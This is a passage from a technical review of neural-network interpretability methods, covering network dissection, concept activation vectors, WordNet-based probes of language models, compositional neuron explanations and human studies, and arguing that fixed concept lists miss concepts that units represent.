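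The next step is to find out whether moving in that direction makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. Write *f*(*x*) for the layer's activations on picture *x*, and *h* for the network's zebra score as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

A positive *S* means a slight push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for that picture. Kim and colleagues compute *S* for every zebra picture and report the fraction where it is positive. If *S* is positive for 170 of 200 pictures, the score for "striped" is 0.85.

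A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so training always produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. The analyst keeps the concept only if its scores across these runs differ significantly from 0.5, the score expected if the concept and the class are unrelated. In one layer of an image classifier, "striped" passed this test for zebras, but "dotted" failed despite a high score.

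The test rules out accidental directions, but it cannot distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for "CEO" with pictures from ImageNet and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three closest photographs all showed pinstripes. The vector evidently captured something about suits, so it is a real case like the earlier hypothetical suit detector labelled "philanthropist". Kim and colleagues present such sorting as a way to discover biases in a set of examples.

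Kim and colleagues found that about 30 pictures of a concept were enough for some tests. They took their concepts from a collection of labelled faces, an image search engine, Broden and ImageNet, so most were English words for which pictures already existed. They acknowledge that any translation into human concepts will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

One of their experiments shows what an analyst can miss by not thinking of a concept. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether the networks still recognised the objects. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, but for cucumbers they sometimes relied on the caption. The concept scores agreed with these results, which is good evidence that the method works when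 the analyst tests the right concept. But the researchers knew to test for captions because they had added them. Someone who tested only "green" and "bumpy" would have obtained two scores, perhaps both significant, and no sign that a network was using the captions.

The same limit applies to Kim and colleagues' medical example, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They tested whether the network used signs that doctors use, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels. For mild disease, the network gave weight to a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often graded mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted could name the mistake because she already had a term for the sign. If the network had used a pattern in the retina that ophthalmologists have no term for, nobody would have collected examples of it.

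### Probes and WordNet's hierarchy

A probe uses the same kind of classifier to test whether a labelled property can be predicted from a network's activations. Kim and colleagues also use their classifiers as probes, and find that colours are easy to predict from every layer of an image network, while people and objects become easier to predict in later layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

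Research on language models sometimes uses WordNet's hierarchy as the labelled property. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe earlier work that recovered the distances between words in WordNet by applying a linear transformation to a model's activations. They use WordNet's "is a kind of" links as their working definition of a hierarchy of meaning.

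Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the most detailed example. They studied Gemma-2B, a language model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its last layer holds a vector for each token. For each synset, they gathered all the words at or below it in WordNet, so "dog" belongs to both the "mammal" and "animal" sets. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary.

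That left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. The test covers less than 1 per cent of WordNet's noun synsets, and nearly all of these must be fairly general, because a narrow entry such as "husky" has far fewer than 50 words under it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also handles only single-token concepts. So the method cannot test whether a model places Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

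For each synset, Park and colleagues used 70 per cent of the words to estimate a concept vector. They looked for a direction along which the synset's words all lie at about the same distance from the average of the whole vocabulary. They then scored the remaining 30 per cent on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. These held-out words averaged close to 1 for most synsets, while random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The model therefore represents most of these WordNet groupings distinctly, and the result is not an artefact of fitting many vectors in a large space.

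Their theory also predicts how a concept relates to its parent. Making a model likelier to mention an animal should not change whether it prefers mammals to birds. If ℓ stands for a concept's vector, this implies that

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The direction that turns "animal" into "mammal" should be at right angles to the direction for "animal". In Gemma, the cosines between such directions were close to 0, as predicted. In a direct test, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, though the log-odds for individual word pairs rose or fell by about 1.2.

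*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post by other researchers on the forum LessWrong, disputes what the right angles mean, arguing that they appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that shuffled vectors also gave right angles, because every "mammal" word is also an "animal" word. When they estimated the parent and child vectors from separately drawn words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

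*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the same estimator to texts about mathematical structures, in two other language models. The theory requires a cosine of 0, but the cosine was about −0.67 between a concept and its parent, hardly different from the −0.70 between a concept and an unrelated one. The two studies differ in subject and material, since the WordNet study used vectors for single words and this one used activations from whole texts. At the least, the geometry found for WordNet's nouns does not hold for every hierarchy of concepts.

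Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation for the geometry. They assume that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near one another in text, and from this they derive much of the same structure. They find it in Gemma and also in word2vec, an older method that learns only from such co-occurrences. If they are right, a model should also group words that occur together for reasons WordNet doesn't record. "Towel", "sunscreen" and "lifeguard" are far apart in a hierarchy of kinds but probably close together in writing about beaches. Park and colleagues' method could estimate a vector for a large enough set of such words, but researchers who choose their sets from WordNet would have no reason to try, because no synset groups them.

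Studies of this type can show that a network has learned WordNet's distinctions, but they cannot count the distinctions that WordNet lacks. Park and colleagues met this problem when illustrating "animal". WordNet divides it into groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", which they considered unintuitive, so they asked ChatGPT for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects and checked them by hand. This was reasonable for an illustration, but it shows that WordNet's hierarchy is only one of several that a researcher could test a model against.

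*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats WordNet's links as the ground truth for which concepts fall under which. When the method combined a model's representations of "dog" and "wolf" to find a more general concept, the results included "predator". The paper counts this as mirroring WordNet, but WordNet's path from "dog" to "animal" includes "canine" and "carnivore", not "predator". The model may be grouping the two animals by what they do, while WordNet groups them by zoological family. If so, treating WordNet as the ground truth makes this small mismatch easy to overlook.

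### Joining labels with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended network dissection by letting a description combine labels. For example, it described one unit as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". As before, the method scores a description by comparing the pixels it matches with the unit's mask.

A combination of labels could describe the unit that responds to shop displays much better. If "window AND shop" picks out 2,500 pixels, 1,400 of which lie in the mask, the score rises from 0.034 to 1,400 / 6,100, or 0.23. The description is then close to correct, although no annotator labelled a display.

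Mu and Andreas tested 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 of Broden's concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to join three of these with AND, OR and AND NOT, so the program uses beam search instead of trying them all. It keeps the ten best descriptions at each length, extends each by one concept, and keeps the ten best results. Beam search can miss the best description even when the concept list contains every concept in it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives a way to compute the true optimum and shows that beam search had missed it for 10 to 40 per cent of explanations when concepts overlapped.

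The units' best scores averaged 0.059 with single labels, not far above the usual threshold, and 0.099 with descriptions of up to ten concepts. Some increase is inevitable because a longer description can be fitted more closely to a unit, so the individual cases are more informative than the average.

Unit 106 had the single label "bullring" with a score of 0.05, which was high enough for network dissection to classify it as a bullring detector. A ten-concept description raised the score to 0.17. It included pitches, baseball fields and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, but excluded football fields. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general. The single label was misleading because it would lead someone to expect no response to a tennis court.

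Single labels also made different units look alike. Fifteen units had "pool table" as their best label, and only 42 per cent of the labels in use belonged to just one unit. Longer descriptions separated many of these units. Some descriptions combined pool tables with arcade machines and slot machines, which suggests games rooms, and others combined them with golf courses and fairways, which suggests smooth green surfaces. In the count of unique detectors, all fifteen would be repetitions of one concept.

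The method described another unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at its pictures and concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Each of the three labels was correct for some of the pictures, and nothing in the output showed that a concept was missing. A person had to infer it from what cradles, buses and fire escapes have in common.

To see how common such cases are, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units with their ten-concept descriptions:

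- 50 had a clear visual theme and descriptions made of related words, such as kinds of tower.
- 28 had a clear visual theme but descriptions made of words with no obvious relation, as with the vertical rails.
- 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.
- The remaining 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

The 28 units make up 22 per cent of the sample. They are the best candidates for representing concepts that the list lacks, and polysemantic units somewhat outnumber them. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a theme. The two kinds of unit can be difficult to tell apart. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like the description of a polysemantic unit unless the reader notices that all three objects have rails.

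Combining labels also has a limit that a better search cannot remove. AND, OR and NOT work on one pixel at a time and use only that pixel's labels, so if two pixels have identical labels, every combination includes both or excludes both. The grass between a horse's legs and the grass on the other side of the field may both be labelled "grass", "green" and "pasture". No combination can then separate them, so none can accurately describe the unit from the earlier example, which responds only to the patch between the legs. Mu and Andreas leave relations such as "above" and "below" to later work.

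Similarly, if the annotators never outlined an object, a combination can describe it only by its colour and surroundings, for instance as a grey part of a kitchen. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, note that explanations may ignore concepts that nobody annotated, and let the user supply new names.

Mu and Andreas used the same approach on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their list of concepts consisted of parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words in the data, and four concepts for how many words the two sentences share. One unit responded mainly to a large overlap in words. The method could identify this only because Mu and Andreas had included overlap in the list, which they did because earlier researchers had suspected networks of relying on it. They caution that a feature missing from the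 annotated data "cannot appear in an explanation", and that the lack of an explanation does not prove that a network lacks the concept.

### What each method returns when the concept is missing

When network dissection leaves a unit unlabelled, a researcher at least knows there is something to look into. A concept that nobody tests with an activation vector or a probe does not appear in the results, and a compositional explanation substitutes the nearest combination of labels for a missing concept. Any of the four methods can also produce a confident result for a concept related to the missing one.

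| Method | Source of the concepts | Result when the right concept is absent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Broden's labels | No label if every score is 0.04 or less; otherwise the nearest label | "Bullring" for a unit that detects sports fields |
| Concept activation vectors | Sets of example pictures chosen by the analyst | The question is never asked, or a related concept gets a high score | Nobody tests for captions; a "CEO" vector picks out pinstripes |
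| Supervised probes | Properties that someone has labelled, such as WordNet's hierarchy | The question is never asked, or a probe for a related property succeeds | No synset groups "towel" with "lifeguard" |
| Compositional explanations | Broden's labels joined by AND, OR and NOT | The nearest combination of labels | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for vertical rails |

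## What papers report about unmatched units, and what people see in them

Papers that use network dissection seldom show the units it leaves unlabelled. They report how many units matched a concept, and often call those units "interpretable". That word suggests that people would find the remaining units meaningless, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Several research groups have collected evidence on this by asking people to describe units or predict what activates them.

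### How papers describe the units that match nothing

There seems to be no survey of how often papers confuse the two claims, so examples can show the range of practices but not how common each one is.

Bau and colleagues ranked networks by interpretability, which they measured by counting the different labels that units in the last convolutional layer received. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking is correct under their definition of interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts, but it does not show that people find AlexNet's units harder to understand than ResNet's. It also partly reflects size, since ResNet's last layer has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of labels by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

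The conclusion that training without human labels is "much weaker at inferring interpretable concepts" rests on the same count. It has some support, because the list can reveal object detectors in networks trained without labels, at least when the task makes objects useful. A network trained to predict the sound that goes with a picture developed a few object detectors, and one trained to solve picture puzzles developed detectors for people's heads.

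The rival reading, that training without labels does less to push a network towards English nouns, is still possible. A network trained to write English captions for photographs had many object detectors, which fits either reading. To decide between them, someone would have to ask people what they see in the unmatched units of the self-supervised networks, but the human ratings in both papers are of units in a network trained with labels.

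Zhou and colleagues separate the two claims when they discuss the method's limits. They say it will miss "difficult-to-name concepts" such as the corner of a room, and very specific ones such as the leg of a wooden stool. The corner of a room is difficult to name only if the name has to be a single word. When they compare networks and training tasks, they use "interpretable" without noting that the method misses such concepts.

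For networks that process text, *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* reports that more than 90 per cent of units are interpretable and calls the rest non-interpretable. One of the non-interpretable units, in a translation network, responds to sentences with many commas. Na and colleagues explain that their method was unlikely to detect this because its candidate concepts were morphemes, words and phrases. They distinguish this unit in their discussion from one for which they found no consistent pattern at all, but they count both as non-interpretable when calculating the percentage.

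Some interpretable units match their assigned concepts only loosely. One unit in a text classifier responds to sentences with a similar tone, and the method aligned it with phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Na and colleagues accept these phrases as capturing the tone indirectly, but a reader who saw only the phrases would expect the unit to respond to a narrower range of sentences.

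Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary just as much. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* still equates a match with interpretability. Other papers make a claim about the label instead of the unit. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of vision transformers (a newer type of image network), analyses only the neurons above a set threshold, on the grounds that one cannot expect every neuron to have a clear label.

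*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) uses similarly careful wording. The researchers took labels proposed for 64 neurons, collected pictures of each from Google Images, and called a label "confirmed" if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activated the neuron. Labels for 32 neurons passed. The term "confirmed" leaves open whether the other 32 neurons have a pattern, but it can make the labels that passed sound more specific than they are. The neuron labelled "field" responded to 94 per cent of the pictures of fields, but also to 75 per cent of the other pictures.

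Leaving out unlabelled neurons avoids calling them meaningless, but it also hides them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) drops every neuron whose alignment with the labels is below 0.025, then sorts the rest into categories. For example, the last layer of a ResNet-50 had 146 neurons for dogs and 31 for birds. Comparing two networks by these categories covers only the neurons that match a label on the list. If one network had many neurons for the gaps between objects, and the list had no label for gaps, the comparison would not show them.

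Some researchers measure interpretability by similarity in WordNet. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. It lists WordNet similarity among the measures and notes that evaluations of image features very often omit any test with people. A WordNet measure could penalise a feature that people understand. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), people who inspected the pictures for sparse autoencoder features judged that the features capture meaningful concepts. One feature captured "a cross-category visual attribute rather than a taxonomic grouping". Its pictures come from different categories, so its WordNet similarity score would presumably be low.

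### Human descriptions of AlexNet's units

Network Dissection compares its labels with descriptions that people had written for units in AlexNet trained on scenes. Three raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase and gave a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, if the raters disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. Other raters then judged whether that phrase was valid. In this part of the paper only, "interpretable" means that a unit's human description passed this check.

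For these units, raters on Mechanical Turk then saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted, and either the human phrase or the network dissection label. Without knowing where the description came from, they answered yes or no when asked if it fit most of the patches.

| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human phrases accepted | Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
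| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |
| All | 882 of 1,376 (64%) | 83% | 58% |

The percentages in the last row are weighted by the number of described units in each layer. They imply that about 370 units had a pattern that people could describe but a dissection label that raters rejected. Some of those rejections must be noise, because the raters also rejected nearly 150 human phrases that had already passed a check. Subtracting these leaves about 220 units, or a sixth of the network's convolutional units.

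The published figures do not show how many of the rejected labels scored above 0.04, so readers cannot divide these labels into concepts the method would have missed and wrong labels it would have reported.

The gap is widest for textures. Raters accepted 82 per cent of the human phrases and 48 per cent of the dissection labels for the 231 texture units, compared with 84 and 65 per cent for the 374 object units. Zhou and colleagues comment that people find textures harder to label than objects. This was true in the first layer, where raters accepted only 68 per cent of the human phrases for textures and 26 per cent of the dissection labels. The last layer had only 23 texture units, but people clearly had words for them, as raters accepted 96 per cent of the human phrases and 39 per cent of the dissection labels.

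It is unclear whether "texture unit" here means that the person or the program described the unit as a texture. If the program did, some of these units may be object detectors that received a texture word as the nearest match, such as the unit that a person called "windows" and network dissection called "chequered".

### Why vocabulary does not explain the whole gap

The comparison favours the human phrases because the table includes a unit only if a human phrase for it had already passed a check. This leaves out any unit that people described badly and network dissection labelled well.

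Even when a label is rejected, the list may contain a better one. A collection of labelled rooms and streets almost certainly has a label for windows, so in that case the scoring probably chose the wrong entry. As the limits on area showed, a concept on the list can still lose to another because it covers too much or too little of the images.

The yes-or-no question is also biased toward general phrases. For the unit labeled "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines", a rater who saw fifteen crosswalks could truthfully accept both labels, but "horizontal lines" would still be acceptable if three of the pictures showed blinds or stairs. People can write such phrases freely, while network dissection has to choose a single entry from Broden. Broden probably has no exact equivalent of "horizontal lines", since each of its classes corresponds to an English word.

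The two kinds of label also come from different evidence. Much like the raters who judged the phrases, the people who wrote them saw only the images that activated a unit most, while network dissection measures overlap across all of Broden. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) criticises this kind of comparison because it tests how well a description fits the most activating images, which may not represent the unit's overall behaviour.

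To separate the causes, researchers could ask people to choose the best entry from Broden's list for each unit, then ask others to judge the choices. A high acceptance rate would indicate that the problem is the scoring, and a low one that it is the list.

The human ratings also act as a filter, leaving 494 units, or 36 per cent, without a valid description. A unit got a valid description only if raters could see a pattern in a small set of patches, put it into a short English phrase and get strangers to agree. A rater who noticed the same kind of curve in every patch, but couldn't put it into words, might have listed the objects instead. The second layer has the lowest share of described units. One would expect many small arrangements of edges and colours there that have no short English name, but its units may also be less orderly than those in other layers. Ratings based on written phrases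 cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The share of units with a pattern that people could recognise may therefore be higher than 64 per cent. But if raters accepted vague phrases too readily, 64 per cent could be too high.

### Descriptions without a list

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected much longer descriptions on a much larger scale. For each of just over 20,000 units from seven networks, they showed three Mechanical Turk workers the fifteen images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked each worker to summarise in one sentence what the regions showed. They told the workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. They used the resulting descriptions, about 60,000 in all, to train a program called MILAN to describe further units.

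One of their examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on grass elsewhere. Like the invented unit that responds to the background between an animal's legs, this real neuron cannot be described accurately with Broden's labels, for the same reasons. Other units respond to the top edges of horizontal objects or to splashes of water, and Hernandez and colleagues note that "splashes" has no clear equivalent on the lists that earlier methods used.

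Some of the workers' descriptions would be hard to fit on any list of objects. For one unit of a ResNet, they wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other". None of Broden's six kinds of label covers how many things there are. All these descriptions are in plain English, so they are evidence of gaps in the list rather than in English.

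People often used adjectives and prepositions to describe units. For AlexNet trained on scenes, adjectives made up 27 per cent of the words used for the first layer and 18 per cent for the last. Prepositions made up more than a tenth in every layer. A preposition usually expresses a relation, such as "on top of", which a list of single words cannot express.

Whether a unit counts as a mixture of concepts can depend on who describes it. The three descriptions of another ResNet unit were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first makes the unit look polysemantic, the second gives it a single visual property, and the third would lead someone to expect no response to a chain.

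Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between workers' descriptions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. Average agreement was low for every network, from 0.17 to 0.27. The four classifiers trained with labels covered that whole range, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, averaged 0.23, so people agreed about DINO's units roughly as well as about the others. This is some evidence against taking the 2017 result to mean that self-supervised training produces units people cannot make sense of. The evidence is indirect because DINO is a later design than the networks in that study, and because two people can agree on a vague description.

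MILAN chooses the description *d* that maximises

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

where *E* is the set of highlighted images. The first term is high if a person would be likely to write *d* for these images. The second, with λ set to 0.2, penalises phrases that people write for many units, so that the program prefers specific descriptions.

On networks left out of MILAN's training, its descriptions had a BERTScore of 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones, while network dissection labels scored 0.21 to 0.25. BERTScore is too coarse to show how much a fixed list loses compared with free text, because the dissection labels scored about as well as one worker's description compared with another's, assuming the two figures were calculated in the same way.

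Another experiment suggests that units poorly described by nouns matter to the network. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then deleted the units 2 per cent at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they started with noun-heavy descriptions or chose at random. Deleting units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than deleting random units. The effect of deleting adjective units may be partly due to their position, since they are most common in early layers, where damage affects every later layer.

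MILAN is weaker evidence than the human descriptions. It used only 1,002 different words in more than 51,000 descriptions, while people used about 4,600. It also describes every unit, so its failures appear as wrong labels instead of unmatched units. It labeled one unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". Later methods use stronger models. In DnD, for example, a vision-language model describes each image and a language model combines the results, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025).

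Kopf and colleagues tested MILAN by having an image generator draw each description. They calculated the chance that a generated picture would activate the unit more than an ordinary one. A score of 0.5 means the description is no better than a random one. Across six networks, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. A method called CLIP-Dissect, which chose descriptions from the 20,000 most common English words and the names of the network's own classes, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95.

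A long list did much better than free text, but two features of the test favoured the list. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator cannot easily draw. The units also came from the second-to-last layer, which feeds the final choice between classes that already have English names. In a separate comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18, descriptions from all the methods tended to score lower in earlier layers.

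### Predicting a unit's response without naming it

People can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, as they do with faces. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a task that requires no words. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. With synthetic reference images, generated to activate the unit as much as possible, they chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Natural photographs helped more, for both experts and lay people.

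Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with 767 randomly selected units from nine image networks. About thirty people judged each unit after seeing nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They were not told whether to look at colours, shapes or objects. With natural images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks.

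That makes it unlikely that a large share of units in these networks are patternless, since nobody could beat chance on a patternless unit except by luck. Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

utility = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

By this measure the reference images are worth about 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, although they contain no label at all.

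Success at the task does not show that a unit represents a single concept. Suppose the nine strongly activating images for the "dog faces and cupcakes" unit include both. A participant who then sees a cupcake next to a tractor will correctly choose the cupcake. A polysemantic unit can therefore score as highly as a unit with one clear concept that the list lacks.

People may also be picking up a superficial pattern. In the standard version, one of the two new images is among the most activating in ImageNet and the other is among the least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. Units that people had found easy in the standard version did not necessarily stay easy.

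One possible reason is that moderately activating images show different concepts from the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the units' activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. But two concepts that activate a unit to overlapping degrees could produce the same smooth curve, so the curve does not rule out polysemantic units.

The results also differ from the 2017 ranking of networks, which put ResNet well ahead of GoogLeNet by number of matched concepts. In the prediction task, none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and with natural images, most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The studies used different versions of ResNet and different layers, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the results suggest that a network can match many more concepts without its units becoming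 easier for people to predict.

Some researchers define a unit's interpretability by how well people can make predictions about it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) measures it as the percentage of participants who choose the right image. Under this definition, a unit that matches no concept on any list can still be interpretable.

Automated versions tend to rely on words again. Chiaburu and colleagues divide images into patches and have a model caption each patch. A language model reads the captions from five strongly activating images and proposes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the feature's activation on patches from other images, again from captions alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If the captions omit the curve or the spacing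 that the feature responds to, the score will be low, even if a person could predict the activations well from the pictures. The score did not correlate with the established interpretability measures that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

Zimmermann and colleagues published the responses for all 767 units but did not sort the units by whether they match a listed concept. With fairly little work, a researcher could make the most useful comparison for unmatched units by running network dissection on the convolutional units among them and checking how often people predicted the unmatched ones correctly.

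## Experiments that change the list and keep the network

Researchers can also test a concept list by labeling the same network with a different list. If a unit that matched nothing on the old list gets a good label from the new one, the old list lacked its concept. If a unit's label changes to something unrelated, at least one of the two labels described the unit incompletely.

Few experiments change only the words. A new list often comes with new pictures or new outlines, and a longer list gives every unit more chances to match a concept by luck.

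### One scene classifier, two collections of pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran network dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, once with labelled pictures from ADE20K and once with pictures from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. In the last layer before the output, 123 of the 512 units scored above 0.04 with both collections, and 60 of those got very different labels from the two. A table in the supplement marks 69 units instead of 60, so the share of the 123 with very different labels is either 49 or 56 per cent. Deciding which labels are very different takes some judgement; the researchers treated "runway" and "airplane" as similar, for example.

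| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Score | Label with Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tvmonitor | 0.086 |
| 104 | cradle | 0.081 | bus | 0.112 |

Vocabulary explains less of this than one might expect. ADE20K has its own label for buses, "autobus", which unit 386 received. Yet ADE20K made unit 257 a tent detector, barely above the threshold, although the unit's score for "bus" on Pascal's pictures is above 0.25, the level Zhou and colleagues used to define a good detector. Both collections also have a label for horses. The photographs differ most. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

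The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels depend on the probe dataset, but weaker evidence that they depend on the list. It tested only one scene classifier because few other datasets have the detailed labels required.

The 123 units also exclude every unit that matched a concept in Pascal but none in ADE20K, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. These units matter most for missed concepts because they would show how a poor choice of probe dataset makes a unit look uninterpretable.

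### Were the relabelled units mixtures?

A unit could also get two unrelated labels because it is polysemantic. If unit 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, each collection might produce the label for whichever object is more common in its pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by looking up each unit's score for the other collection's label. The supplement to the published version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), lists the results for all 69 units. Unit 239 scored only 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K's pictures and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal's. Only seven units scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same pictures, and the researchers concluded that polysemantic units were not the cause of the differing labels.

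The check cannot support that conclusion for many of the units. If horses are as rare in ADE20K as dogs are, they may cover too little area for any unit to reach 0.04, even one that responds to every horse.

Pascal and ADE20K also use different names for some objects. Pascal's "bus", "train" and "airplane" are "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane" in ADE20K. Of the 69 units, 18 have one of these three Pascal labels, and all 18 score exactly 0.0 for that label on ADE20K's pictures, most likely because the program searched ADE20K for a name that ADE20K doesn't use. Another nine units, labeled "tvmonitor" or "pottedplant", also score zero, and those spellings look specific to Pascal too. For these 27 units, the scores on ADE20K's pictures probably don't measure whether the unit responds to the object.

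A unit's winning score is the upper limit for its other labels. Unit 257 can't have scored more than 0.042 for "autobus", because "tent" won with that score. But "washer" won unit 309 with 0.109, so "autobus" could have scored well above the threshold there without appearing in the results.

A unit might also detect a single thing that neither collection names. Unit 104 is labeled "cradle" with ADE20K and "bus" with Pascal. Mu and Andreas described a unit, also in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and judged that it detects vertical rails. Four of the 69 units are labeled "horse" with Pascal, and with ADE20K three of those are labeled "chair", "swivel chair" and "pool table", all of which have legs. This may be a coincidence, and only someone who looked at the units' pictures could tell. But if a concept were missing from both lists, its unit would get the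 nearest label in each, and the two labels would differ in this way.

### Two directions for one word

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors for 32 words, once on each collection. They compared the two vectors for each word by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was close to 0, at 0.078 in the published text and 0.087 in the table beside it. The 32 values in the supplement average 0.0875, so the table appears to be right.

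The vectors could detect their concepts. For "chair", the ADE20K vector ranked a picture with a chair above one without in 90.5 per cent of comparisons on ADE20K's pictures, and the Pascal vector did so in 89.6 per cent on Pascal's. Yet the cosine between the two vectors was 0.034. Across all the concepts, the cosine ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling".

Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√512, or 0.044, of zero. Since 29 of the 32 cosines are positive and their average is twice that size, the two vectors for a word are related, but only weakly.

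Some of the difference may come from the random examples used to train the vectors rather than from the collections. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that a concept's vector changes with these examples, with a variance that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* random examples. Training two "chair" vectors on separate halves of ADE20K would show how low the cosine falls when the collection stays the same, but Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their result still shows that a label can mislead, because "chair" is on both lists and a finding that it matters to a network could refer to either of two nearly unrelated directions.

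### Limits that more words cannot remove

Another of their tests measures what a set of probe pictures leaves out, regardless of how the pictures are labelled. The researchers erased the scene classifier's final layer and retrained it on the probe pictures to reproduce the classifier's original answers. The retrained layer reproduced 63.7 per cent of those answers with Pascal's pictures and 75.7 per cent with ADE20K's. In a similar test on a bird classifier, where the probe pictures also showed birds, the figure was 89.3 per cent. The retrained layer could use everything in the layer below it, named or not, so a longer concept list would not have helped it reproduce the rest.

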